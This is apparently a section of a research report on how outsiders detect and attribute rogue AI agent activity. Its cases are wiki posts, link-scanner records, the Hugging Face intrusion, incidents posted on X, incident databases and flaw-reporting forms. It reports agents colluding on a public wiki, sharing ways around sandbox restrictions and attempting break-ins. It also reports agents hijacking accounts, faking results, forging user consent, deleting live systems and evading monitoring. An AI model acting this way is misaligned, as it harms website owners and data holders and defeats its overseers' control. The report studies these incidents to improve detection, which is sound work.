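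Asking an AI model where an AI agent might go is a sensible way to search. It may also help explain how so many agents ended up on the same obscure site, which Willison leaves open. Willison suggests that the model could have learned about the wiki in training, which would have led later agents there. But if Kimi put the wiki's software near the top of its list, separate agents could have arrived at the site independently. Nothing on the wiki can settle which explanation is right, though OpenAI's training records might.

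TechSpot dates the discovery to late August, three months after the agents' first edits on DseWiki. Around the same time, OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published their final reports on the Hugging Face attack, and neither explicitly mentioned the wiki.

Agents were easy to notice on DseWiki because almost nobody else used it. They made about 13,000 edits there in one week, which would be hard to notice on the English Wikipedia. Searches like this one therefore find agents mostly on quiet sites, and the resulting list of affected websites is little help in estimating how often agents appear on busy ones.

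### Saving the evidence

Wikis keep unusually good records. Stanford's *How to Investigate Wikipedia* (2021) explains that Wikipedia publishes its revision histories, user actions, traffic statistics and some users' IP addresses. A site that anyone can edit needs this openness to catch vandals. DseWiki is unrelated to Wikipedia but also keeps old versions of its pages, so Von Arx and colleagues could rebuild most of what the moderator had deleted. They put their own copy online.

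The agents also tried to save pages. On 19 June one of them noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and it made a backup whose name would come last.

Some pages cannot be recovered. DseWiki saves every edit longer than 64 characters, and Fractal, another wiki the agents used, saves those over 100, so shorter edits can be lost when their page is deleted. This affected only a few pages and hardly weakens the researchers' account, but it means that two sites with the same amount of agent activity can leave quite different amounts of evidence. A site that kept no history would have left no evidence once its owner cleaned up, as a responsible owner would.

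### Working out whose agents they were

Attribution means establishing which model carried out an action and who ran it. No single piece of evidence from DseWiki was enough to do this, and the table lists the main pieces and the weakness of each.

| Evidence | What it suggests | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3,700 self-chosen names, many in the style of "OpenAIResearcher" | The agents believed they were OpenAI's | Anyone can choose any name on an open wiki |
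| 98.5% of about 17,000 edits came from Microsoft Azure addresses | The agents ran on Microsoft's cloud | Azure has many customers |
| Within minutes of an edit, OpenAI's page-fetching tool usually requested the same page | The agents used OpenAI's models | ChatGPT's ordinary users rely on the same tool |
| Timed tasks in a common format, which the researchers found in no public test collection | One organisation was running private tests or training | The researchers may have missed the collection |
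| Addresses registered to OpenAI visited from 21 June, and the edits stopped on 22 June | OpenAI staff found the agents and shut them down | The timing is circumstantial |

The account names are the weakest evidence. Nolan reported that only about half of the accounts referred to OpenAI, and a prankster could have made up the rest. The fetching tool is better evidence because OpenAI publishes the addresses it uses, and the researchers counted 380,901 requests from those addresses in June. But this shows only that OpenAI's models were involved, since a customer could have rented machines from Azure and run the same models on them.

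Von Arx and colleagues gave several reasons to reject this alternative. Running thousands of agents for six weeks would be unusually expensive for anyone outside an AI company. The agents also tried to attack the wiki and impersonate its administrator, and OpenAI's safeguards for outside customers would probably have blocked at least one of those attempts. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is decisive, because a well-funded company could afford the expense and safeguards sometimes fail.

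The staff visits are much harder to explain away. Thirteen of the addresses were in blocks that a public registry assigns to OpenAI, and the visitors browsed the way people do. Another 42 addresses followed a very similar pattern. It would be odd for so many OpenAI employees to start reading an abandoned German wiki the day before the agents' activity stopped if an outside customer had been responsible.

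The researchers could see these visits only because DseWiki's host publishes its visitors' addresses, which very few sites do. On an ordinary website they would have had only the names, the cloud provider and the tasks. That would still have been a decent case, but OpenAI could have disputed it more easily. OpenAI confirmed the attribution, but this is a single success with unusually rich evidence, and it doesn't show how often the same reasoning would go wrong with less evidence.

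Later finds have been less substantial. *Incident Investigations*, a page run by the nonprofit AI research lab Transluce, includes two volunteer reports from 14 October 2026. One describes searches of five historical newspaper archives that look like a new agent task, and lists the model and its operator as unknown. The other names several models, including MiniMax M3, GLM 5 and Grok 4.5, that tried to get around website restrictions during runs of public tests, though it is not established that any succeeded. These names identify the developers but not necessarily the people responsible, since anyone can run a public test on a model that somebody else built. Incident records therefore need separate fields for the model and the operator, because a single "company" field could lead readers to blame the wrong party.

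### What the posts show about purpose

The posts made the agents' task fairly clear. An agent had to answer a series of questions, usually five, by looking things up on the web. In one example, it had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then waited more than 43 minutes, during which it could search and experiment but didn't know what would come next. For later questions it might have only 65 seconds. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so an agent that found another's notes could reply at once.

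The agents used a message board to ask for answers, pool results and exchange ways around their restrictions. According to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, three posts called the group a "swarm."

Von Arx and colleagues could not see the agents' private reasoning and are unsure whether the tasks were part of training or of a test. They define "collude" as cooperating to gain an advantage in a way the developers did not intend, regardless of what the agents understood. The evidence does not show that the agents consciously plotted together.

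### Dating the activity

The account names contain a trap. Many include a date, as in "OAIResearchMar26" or "OpenAIJul3Watcher", and an investigator could easily take March as the start of the activity. The researchers think each agent had been told that it was running on a different, randomly assigned date. Reliable dates come from the website's own records, which give this sequence:

- 11 May: agents try to edit another public wiki.
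- 24 May: they begin posting lists of links on DseWiki.
- 2 June: a moderator notices the spam and starts cleaning up.
- 16 June: activity jumps, and the agents begin to message one another in large numbers.
- 21 June: addresses linked to OpenAI staff start visiting.
- 22 June: the edits stop, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July.

The visits on 21 June came almost eleven weeks before publication. That sounds longer than the "weeks" that Reuters' sources described. Both accounts could be true, since whoever stopped the agents in June may not have told senior managers. The log of those visits could help the Commission judge whether OpenAI's report met the EU Code's deadlines.

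Machine-written databases can get dates wrong. The OECD monitor that misdated the affair to spring 2024 has a second entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), that dates it to May 2023. Someone who merged both entries with the researchers' timeline could count one affair as three incidents in three different years.

### Publishing with redactions

The researchers released the posts as a searchable collection and a download. They tried to remove all personal information, and they left out legitimate human traffic except for the moderators' deletions of agent pages. The same day, Willison turned the collection into a database that anyone could query.

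The researchers decided which posts came from agents and published only those, so an outsider can't use the download to check whether they wrongly left any out. With more than 3,700 names involved, some mistakes seem likely, though probably too few to change the overall findings. Publishing everything would have been worse, because an IP address can be traced to somebody's home or office. The researchers warn readers that visiting the original wiki will make their own IP address public.

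Their redactions do not cover the agents' methods. Some posts contain tips for getting around technical restrictions, and Willison's article reproduces one. The tips help defenders close the gaps, but they also help anyone who wants to copy them. Publication was probably right for a case this important, but it would be better for later investigators to show the most usable details to the affected companies first.

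### How many other sites?

The open data let other people search for the same text elsewhere. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, published on 9 September, drew on findings from six individuals or groups. Many looked for strings that appeared on both DseWiki and another site at about the same time. Others matched usernames or obscure questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. Some could also trace the activity to Azure.

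An identical string on two sites in the same week is strong evidence, and the timing rules out hoaxers who copied the text after 4 September. Similar usernames are weaker evidence. An interest in Iowa's cancer figures is very weak evidence on its own, since plenty of students and health workers might look them up.

The investigators agreed that there were more than ten further sites but disagreed on the number. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents accessed more websites to communicate than originally believed* reported that Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide, had counted at least 10, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI had counted 18, and Von Arx's group had credible evidence for 23. Fortune (2026) reported at least 12, and Axios reported 14 for Swarmchasers, a volunteer group on the chat service Discord. The investigators probably set different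 thresholds for a match. Von Arx and colleagues had formally added only 10 sites to their report by 10 September, which suggests that they applied a stricter standard there than in their count of 23.

Six groups reached similar conclusions, but not fully independently. Many of them started from the same German data, so a mistake in it could carry over into their results. Reuters could not verify each claim itself. Axios reported that most of the finds consisted of a handful of posts and that nobody had yet traced most of the new sites to a company.

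Still, the searches showed that DseWiki was not the only site affected. Reuters listed a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008, two Polish technology workers' personal websites, and link shorteners at Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto. Byrd told Fortune that the new finds pointed to activity before and after the period the original report covered. OpenAI did not say how many sites its agents had used, but it told Reuters that a broader review had so far found nothing to match the Hugging Face attack in severity or scale.

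### An earlier start in the records of a link scanner

All these searches started from the German wiki. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of source in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, published on Transluce's site on 23 September. Urlquery.net is a security service that visits web addresses to check them and keeps public reports of many of these scans. Agents had been using it to reach pages that they could not open directly, so each attempt could leave a dated report. The team released a dataset of about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that may have come from agents.

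Until then, the earliest known activity of this kind was an attack on RubyGems, a public store of software packages, that began in May 2026. The scans found earlier activity on 6 March, when an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried one technique after another as each failed. The last of these techniques appears in thousands of requests from mid-April onward. Many of these requests went to the data sources that the DseWiki agents wanted, and their number fell sharply on the day the wiki went quiet.

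This shared stop is the best evidence that the two sets of traces belong together. Agents from unrelated companies might well use the same public data sources, but they would be unlikely to all stop on the same day. The link to the March case is weaker, because that case came weeks before most of the traffic and resembles it mainly in technique.

The evidence for November 2025 is weaker still. It consists of bursts of requests for historical theme-park figures and Thai government data. Cable and colleagues are less confident that these came from the same agents because the attempts were simpler, although they targeted some of the same sources. March is therefore a fairly secure starting date, and OpenAI could use its own logs to confirm or rule out an earlier start in November.

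The team also found three attempts to break into providers of public data between 25 May and 21 June. The targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA, and an Australian government health agency, whose case became a political issue the day the study came out. Each attempt involved only a few probes, and none appears to have succeeded. Cable and colleagues link the Data USA and Australian attempts to the DseWiki agents, whose involvement OpenAI had already confirmed. The agents were looking up ordinary statistics and had not been told to hack anything, so a company that monitored for this behavior only during cybersecurity tests would have missed it.

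They also tentatively suggest that the agents may have learned the behaviour over one or more training runs. In November agents may have used the scanner just to look things up, by March they were getting around access limits, and by May they were attempting break-ins. This sequence fits the idea, but it would also fit a company running far more agents each month or giving them harder questions. Public scans can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

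A week later the team published a second study, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), which added data from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that visitors can ask to save a page. The team found two more failed break-in attempts, against a civil-rights data site of the US Department of Education and against Canada's national archives. Agents had also probed the sites of the White House, several federal departments, and agencies in five states, sometimes against the sites' stated rules. The team found no case in either dataset of agents obtaining non-public information.

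That finding covers only what the two services recorded and left open to view. Urlquery.net also allows private scans, which outsiders cannot see. A separate team at the security firm Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours examining the same kind of public evidence. The team reported in *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) that agents had got into staging environments, the unfinished copies of websites that developers use for testing. Some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible, and the team concluded that public information could not rule out access to sensitive data. This does not contradict Transluce's conclusion. Ruling out such access would require checking the affected organisations' logs.

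### Signals from networks and code

The 2026 investigators found agents through text that the agents had written on, or sent through, public websites. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 23 June 2026) covers a broader set of signals that outsiders might use to detect an AI system operating beyond human control. The researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 unnamed specialists in fields from AI security to nuclear non-proliferation and human-rights investigations. From this they listed 12 observable traces and rated each for how feasible it is to monitor and how much it would reveal.

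The table gives seven of their ratings. Its last column compares each trace with the cases of 2026.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value | In the 2026 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing far more than the task needs, or using advanced skills for a trivial goal | High | High | Yes: break-in attempts during ordinary data searches |
| Network traffic to the companies that serve AI models | Medium | High | Not visible to outsiders |
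| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing | Medium | High | Not visible without the operator's records |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copying across machines | Low (high with a regulator's access) | High | Connections visible where a site or scanner published its records |
| Activity in public code repositories, including leaked keys | High | Medium | Played no part in finding the DseWiki agents |
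| Statistical fingerprints, such as favoured domains and cloud providers | Medium | Medium | Central to attribution |
| Constant activity at a non-human pace | Medium | Low (easy to mimic) | The reason DseWiki stood out |

The interviewees had the most confidence in network traffic to model providers. A capable agent has to send its context to a model at every reasoning step, and a few cloud companies run most of the machines that host such models. Someone who can monitor connections to those companies might notice an agent running where none should be. Bollinger and colleagues call this the most reliable structural detection point currently available.

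Ordinary researchers cannot watch the traffic between a rented machine and a model provider, so the paper's claim that outsiders can monitor it without privileged access is hard to accept. Network operators and model providers can watch it, but the paper acknowledges that these companies are not currently looking for AI safety risks. When a developer runs agents in-house, as OpenAI did, the traffic may never leave networks that the developer or its cloud host controls. These limits are a reason to get cloud companies to share data.

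Domain and certificate records are open to anyone. Passive DNS databases store which domain names have pointed to which machines over time. Certificate transparency logs list the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections, so a new site often appears in them soon after someone sets it up. If an agent copied itself to new servers and registered addresses for them, an investigator could use these records to connect the servers. The DseWiki agents did not do this. They wrote on websites that other people had run for years, which would not have changed either kind of record. Bollinger and colleagues nevertheless place this approach among their three top priorities, although in their table they rate its feasibility as low without a regulator's help.

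Public code repositories are easier to search for unusual patterns of code contributions, exposed keys, and vulnerable software that agents depend on. But reading a repository normally leaves no public trace. When one of OpenAI's models searched public code for working API keys in May, it changed nothing that an outside investigator could have seen. The key's owner would have had a better chance of noticing, from a log of its use.

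The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, based on interviews and reading. They say that nobody had validated the framework against real incidents, because none had been confirmed, so the DseWiki affair was an early, if imperfect, test. Constant activity at a non-human pace had the lowest value rating of any signal, yet it was what made the wiki so conspicuous. The low rating is still reasonable, because a simple spam script would have produced the same flood of edits, and the researchers needed the rest of their evidence to show that AI agents had made them.

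Bollinger and colleagues conclude that open sources are "complementary, not primary". Outsiders can find anomalies, follow trends and build the case for access to closed records, but they can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence from public material alone. The events of 2026 support this. The wiki agents had been gone for two months when the researchers found them, so the researchers' work helped explain the incident but could not have stopped it. Bollinger and colleagues also want a permanent international body to do this monitoring.

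Agents that work inside an organisation are even harder to see. For example, Bollinger and colleagues describe a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that was asked to fix a routine bug in December 2025. It decided to delete and rebuild a live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Customers could see the outage, but no public log would have shown them that an agent had caused it.

An agent is hardest for outsiders to see when it runs entirely on private machines with its own copy of a model. It sends no traffic to a model provider, rents nothing from a cloud company and needs no domain name. Outsiders can see it only when it interacts with someone else's system, and even then its edits may come from a home internet address that looks like any other person's. Bollinger and colleagues warn that outsiders can observe less of an agent's activity as people move agents from the cloud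 to their own hardware. The model's developer may also have no transcripts to share, because whoever downloaded the model holds the only logs.

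## User transcripts, news reports and incident databases

When an agent runs on a private machine, its user may be the only person who sees it misbehave. Some users post what they saw. Journalists write up the more dramatic cases, public databases collect those stories, and a few outsiders report faults directly to developers. All of these sources depend on somebody noticing a problem and thinking it worth reporting.

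### Screenshots and shared chats

In April 2026, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published *Scheming in the wild*. They searched users' posts on X (formerly Twitter) for evidence of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They wanted examples from ordinary use because a model may recognise a laboratory test and behave differently. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which can be misaligned but not covert, such as openly ignoring an instruction, or covert but not misaligned.

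They looked for two kinds of transcript, share links and screenshots. A share link opens a conversation on the chatbot company's website, so a user can't edit the text, although the page may not show instructions that the user gave the model beforehand. A screenshot is easy to alter, but it can show an agent working in a programmer's command line, where share links don't exist. The person posting a screenshot also usually explains what happened.

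The study had four stages:

1. **Collection.** The researchers gathered 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI together with a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a chat link.
2. **Pre-screening.** A cheap language model threw out irrelevant posts, with instructions to keep anything borderline. It kept 183,420.
3. **Scoring.** A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Its instructions were to choose the lower score when unsure and to assume an ordinary error when in doubt.
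4. **Incident analysis.** The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and came from real use rather than experiments. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

The 183,420 posts that Shaffer Shane and colleagues call transcripts in their abstract are just those that passed a deliberately lenient filter. Only about one in 200 scored 5 or more.

A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot that clearly shows misaligned or covert behaviour, and a scheming-related explanation must be more plausible than an ordinary one. The evidence can still be partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 would have reduced the total to 182.

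In the incident that scored 8, an agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him. This case has better evidence than most, because the maintainer wrote his own account and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which contained no request for anything like this.

To remove duplicates, software first grouped posts with similar wording. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their texts were similar enough. The researchers checked 14 viral incidents by hand. The software might mistakenly treat reports from two users whose Claude agents deleted files in the same month as one incident, or count two very different accounts of one deletion as separate incidents.

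The researchers also compared the scoring model with people. Two expert reviewers scored 52 posts, and their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Opus 4.6's agreement with the reviewers' consensus was 0.77. That is a good result, but it probably overstates the model's reliability a little, because the researchers chose Opus as the best of nine models on the same 52 posts, and a consensus of two people is more stable than either person's scores alone. The test also couldn't show whether the posts were genuine, since a convincing fake would fool both the reviewers and the model.

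### What the users saw

Several of the incidents involve agents getting around an explicit restriction. After one operator revoked an agent's access to Discord, the agent took over another agent's account and kept posting. Gemini, running in a planning-only mode, reportedly started a second agent that had permission to change the code. When Gemini refused to help Claude Code transcribe a video, Claude Code reworded its request to describe the job as a service for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied.

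Other cases involve sustained pretence. A user asked an agent running on Kimi to start Claude Opus. The agent failed and then pretended to be Opus for seven hours. Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, spent months giving a user ticket numbers and review times for a queue that did not exist.

Most of the harm was minor or reversible, but some was serious. Claude Code ran a command that destroyed a live system holding two and a half years of student submissions, and Google's Antigravity erased a user's whole drive when asked to clear a cache. An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency treasury sent a stranger tokens worth about $270,000. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that poor understanding of instructions may explain these cases better than scheming does. That makes them weaker evidence of scheming, but they still belong in an incident record because data and money were lost whatever the cause.

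Like developers' own reports, the posts are better evidence of what an agent did than of why. Some cases include a confession, such as a coding agent's explanation that it had faked results "so you'd stop being angry". Models often agree with a user who accuses them, so such a confession may reflect that tendency rather than the agent's actual reason. The researchers make a similar point about incidents where the main evidence is a model's written reasoning, which does not always match what produced its behaviour.

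The study's sample leans towards programmers because many X users work in technology, so it probably overrepresents coding agents and underrepresents chatbots in schools, hospitals and government offices. Professional programmers may also be unable to post transcripts that contain their employer's code. The study misses AI developers' internal runs almost entirely. No ordinary user was watching the agents on DseWiki, and even if someone had posted a screenshot, the scoring model might have classed the episode as a test and excluded it.

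### Interpreting the fivefold rise

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month of their data and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed pre-screening grew 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to about 53,450, and posts that combined AI with any negative reaction grew 1.3-fold. Several quantities multiply together to produce the number of incidents:

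*incidents counted = uses of AI × misbehaviour per use × share noticed × share posted with evidence × share the scorer accepts*

The comparison with other posts mainly controls for how much people were discussing the subject. The proportion of pre-screened posts with credible evidence rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, but it should have stayed about the same if the only change had been more complaints about deceptive AI. Growth in online discussion therefore explains only part of the increase in credible incidents.

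It can't control for the first term, because the number of posts doesn't track the number of agent runs. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, and a series of models built for long tasks launched during the five months. A programmer who leaves an agent working all day gives it far more chances to misbehave than someone asking a chatbot for recipes, even if both write one post a month. The total could also rise while models improved. For example, if misbehaviour per use halved while use grew tenfold, the total would rise fivefold.

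The comparison also cannot separate more misbehaviour from better documentation. Coding agents print a running log of their actions, which is easy to screenshot, and by March users may have learned that posts without screenshots attract sceptics. The researchers' significance tests put the probability of such an increase in daily incidents arising by chance below one in ten billion, but chance was not the main rival explanation. The researchers acknowledge that more capable models, wider use, changed reporting habits and a changed tendency to scheme could each have contributed.

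The centre has since turned its prototype into a continuing project, the Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) reported that the observatory had recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news summary, gave the counts as 158 in June, 306 in July and 338 in the 30 days to 7 August. The 30-day count averages 11.3 incidents a day, above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March.

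These daily rates make the near-doubling look less dramatic. July averaged 9.9 incidents a day, about the same as the last month of the original study, and the new record was only about 8% above the March peak. June is the odder month, at 5.3 a day. It seems unlikely that people used agents half as much in June as in March, so the drop probably had another cause, perhaps a change in the models, in what users chose to post or in the data collection. Publicity about the Hugging Face break-in could have pushed the count up again.

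Sina's text gives a running total of 1,664 incidents identified by 9 August, while its headline dates them all to 2026. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) likewise reported more than 1,600 "so far in 2026". If the total includes the original study's incidents, some of them date from 2025.

The observatory's examples include agents that inserted a forged user message to simulate consent, and one that imitated a user's writing style to fabricate an instruction to delete source code. Most of its cases have caused no major harm, so the term "loss of control" overstates much of this collection. Readers who take it to mean an AI system that nobody can stop will misread the numbers.

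### Databases built from the news

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and editors review it before publication. Sidhu and colleagues note that the database runs a leaderboard to encourage submissions. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that it added 148 incidents, numbered 1471 to 1618, from May through July. Its front page has since listed incident 1697, about a California police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing.

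The AIAAIC Repository, run by independent researchers, works similarly. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the two collections as of 5 May 2024, when AIAAIC held 905 incidents and the AI Incident Database held 657. AIAAIC had already numbered one of its entries 1449. Entry numbers can therefore be much higher than the number of incidents, so 1697 is better read as a rough upper limit for the AI Incident Database than as an exact count.

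The OECD's monitor is far larger because it is largely automated. It takes articles from a commercial news service, Event Registry, groups those about the same event, and uses AI to write summaries and labels. In autumn 2026 it listed about 18,712 incidents and hazards. That total mixes hazards with actual harm and counts some events twice, including the DseWiki affair, so the totals don't show that the OECD finds eleven times as much AI harm as the volunteers do.

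All three collections depend heavily on journalists. Agarwal and Nene found that the *Guardian* had supplied 143 of the reports in the AI Incident Database, followed by the *Verge* and the *New York Times*. Nearly half of AIAAIC's incidents concerned the United States alone, while China accounted for 5.9% and India for 2.3%. These shares reflect which newspapers the contributors read more than where AI fails.

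Journalists prefer events that are new, emotional or involve an identifiable victim. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect this preference to exclude technical failures that kill nobody, and report that the AI Incident Database captured only a small fraction of their incidents. For example, a coding agent that lies about saving a file is unlikely to make the news. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries in three months, while the observatory recorded 464 incidents in June and July. Different definitions explain part of that gap, and newsworthiness probably explains much of the rest.

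News reports also reach incident databases late. Someone has to notice the event and tell a reporter, an editor has to publish the story, and then a volunteer has to submit it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues put the delay for existing databases at days to months. The licence-plate case entered through a report of the officer's guilty plea, which came only after an investigation. Automated collection, as at the OECD, shortens only the last step.

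A small number of people decide what the volunteer collections contain. Agarwal and Nene calculated that four named contributors had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. This probably makes the entries more consistent, since experienced contributors know the rules, but coverage then depends on what those people read and how much free time they have. The yearly total could therefore rise just because one of them had more time to contribute.

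News-based counts also grow when newspapers publish more about AI. The OECD tries to correct for this by showing incidents as a share of all AI news, and reports that the share has fallen even though incidents have been getting more attention. Shaffer Shane and colleagues used a similar correction on X and found the opposite trend. The two results are compatible because AI news includes product launches, share prices and politics, and coverage of these can grow without any change in how AI systems behave.

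MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tracker that uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's reports under five sets of categories, to make them easier to analyse. The MIT team compared eight models with two expert reviewers to see whether the models were as consistent as the reviewers. The tracker is useful because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, the database hosts several classification schemes and nobody has applied any of them to every entry. Better labels would make trends among recorded incidents clearer, but they can't add incidents that the press didn't cover.

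### Reporting faults directly to developers

Outsiders can also report problems to a developer privately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) compares 12 reporting systems from AI developers, cybersecurity bodies and incident databases, and draws on consultations with 49 experts at 32 organisations. It defines a "flaw" as any condition or behaviour that lets an AI system violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw need not have harmed anyone, so the term covers near misses and faults that a researcher provoked on purpose.

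The first obstacle to reporting was finding the right form. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which faults each channel accepted. OpenAI had one form for objectionable content and another, run by the security company Bugcrowd, for vulnerabilities. Forms ranged from 7 fields on Bugcrowd's to 53 on that of MITRE, a US research organisation. Only 3 of the 12 reporting systems allowed anonymous reports.

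A longer reporting form isn't necessarily more useful. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they needed to know the model, its version, how the user had accessed it and where the user was, since the same model can behave differently in different products. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box. A longer form could collect these details but would put off some reporters, and a person whose website had been visited by an unknown agent could not supply them.

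Longpre and colleagues found "little evidence" that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when rival models could plausibly have the same weakness. Yet their survey shows that Anthropic's and Google's forms and OpenAI's Bugcrowd form all allow for public disclosure and some coordination with other organisations. The researchers compared forms and policies and did not follow individual reports, so their finding covers only visible sharing. Developers may also share reports privately, but outsiders cannot check how much.

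Some techniques for defeating safeguards work on several companies' models, and whoever discovers one has to fill in a separate form for each company to report it. If that person tells only one developer, the others may stay exposed.

FLARE-AI, the system that the researchers built in response, lets a reporter describe a problem once and choose who receives the report. Reporters answer three yes-or-no questions about whether harm has already occurred, whether a malicious person could exploit the fault, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. Because even possessing such material may be a crime, the system sends those reporters to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the file. Other reporters must complete 6 fields and can complete up to 30.

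The system then produces a file in a standard format that other software can read. The reporter can keep the file or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. If the report names a model, the system suggests suitable recipients. Its designers worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the AI Incident Database, among others, and several organisations have committed to receiving reports through it.

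This would remove a lot of pointless work, and a common format would make reports easier to compare later. However, FLARE-AI stores nothing centrally by default. That protects reporters and avoids a store of unfixed faults that attackers could steal, but it also means the system doesn't build a shared record. Each recipient decides what to do with its copy, so a developer could still file it away and tell nobody. The system doesn't prepare reports for regulators either.

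Longpre and colleagues tested early versions of their reporting form with security researchers who used them to report real flaws, then fixed confusing terms and added missing options. They have not yet measured whether the system increases reporting or speeds up repairs. They consulted mostly people in North America and Europe, so a form that suits security researchers there may not suit users elsewhere.

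### Biases of the channels

The table compares the channels.

| Channel | Who reports | What it misses | Delay | How easily faked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts on X | Mostly technically skilled users | Internal runs, confidential work, faults users don't recognise | Possibly minutes to detect; July's count came out in late August | Easily with screenshots, much less so with share links |
| AI Incident Database and AIAAIC | A few regular contributors, mostly using press reports | Technical failures, near misses, countries with little English-language coverage | Days to months | Harder, since editors review entries, but a false press story could pass |
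| OECD monitor | Journalists, through automated collection | Anything the press ignores | As long as the press takes | A rumour can enter if a news outlet repeats it |
| Forms sent to developers | Security researchers and some users | People who can't find the form or identify the model | Quick for the developer; the public may never hear | Easy to invent, but the developer can try to reproduce the fault |

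The OECD monitor includes at least one doubtful story. In July 2026 the OECD listed a claim, taken from a viral Reddit post, that a software company had laid off more than 90% of its developers because of Claude Fable 5. The claim may be true, but the company is unnamed and so can't be asked to confirm or deny it.

The sources also draw on one another. Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, so an event that appears in both may have only one origin. In August the OECD monitor added the observatory's count as an entry. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) counts a news story about more than 300 incidents as a single incident.

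## Victims, outside investigators and government testers

People who post screenshots or fill in report forms see an AI system only from the outside, but a few other outsiders have access to more evidence. A company that an agent breaks into has server logs that the agent's developer can't edit. Investigators invited into a developer's offices can read what a model wrote while it was misbehaving, and a government institute that runs its own tests keeps a record of every run. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best case for judging such evidence, because the victim, OpenAI and a team of invited investigators all published long accounts of it.

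### Who knew what about the break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox with some safeguards switched off, to measure the most its models could do. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but most of the hacking came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release.

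The trouble started two months earlier, according to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. On 8 May an agent in training got a task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, OpenAI's internal store of software packages, but left a file there. On 12 May an agent missing a different file left a note asking whether anyone could upload it. Other agents found notes like this one, and the message board grew from these notes. By 26 May agents were using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. At about the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also detected some of the forbidden internet access.

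On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders correctly determined that ExploitGym agents were using the board and moving through the network, but on-call staff then advised that the test could keep running. The Artifactory outage of 4 July prompted a new investigation, which found that an intruder had gained administrator control of Artifactory. About a week after OpenAI's responders had identified the board, the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't realise that it existed or why it mattered. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

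Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The June alert was a case of failing to act, because the monitor worked but the information did not reach anyone who would use it. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

On 8 July agents built a new board, and by the next day they had reached the internet again. They collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

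Several layers of Hugging Face's defences detected parts of the intrusion and raised alerts, but nobody gave the alerts a high enough priority or connected them while the attack was running, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises the company's own report. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that the defences had blocked numerous attempts over several days without anyone reacting. Both companies had working alarms but underrated them. Most of the break-in also fell on a weekend, which probably hindered the response.

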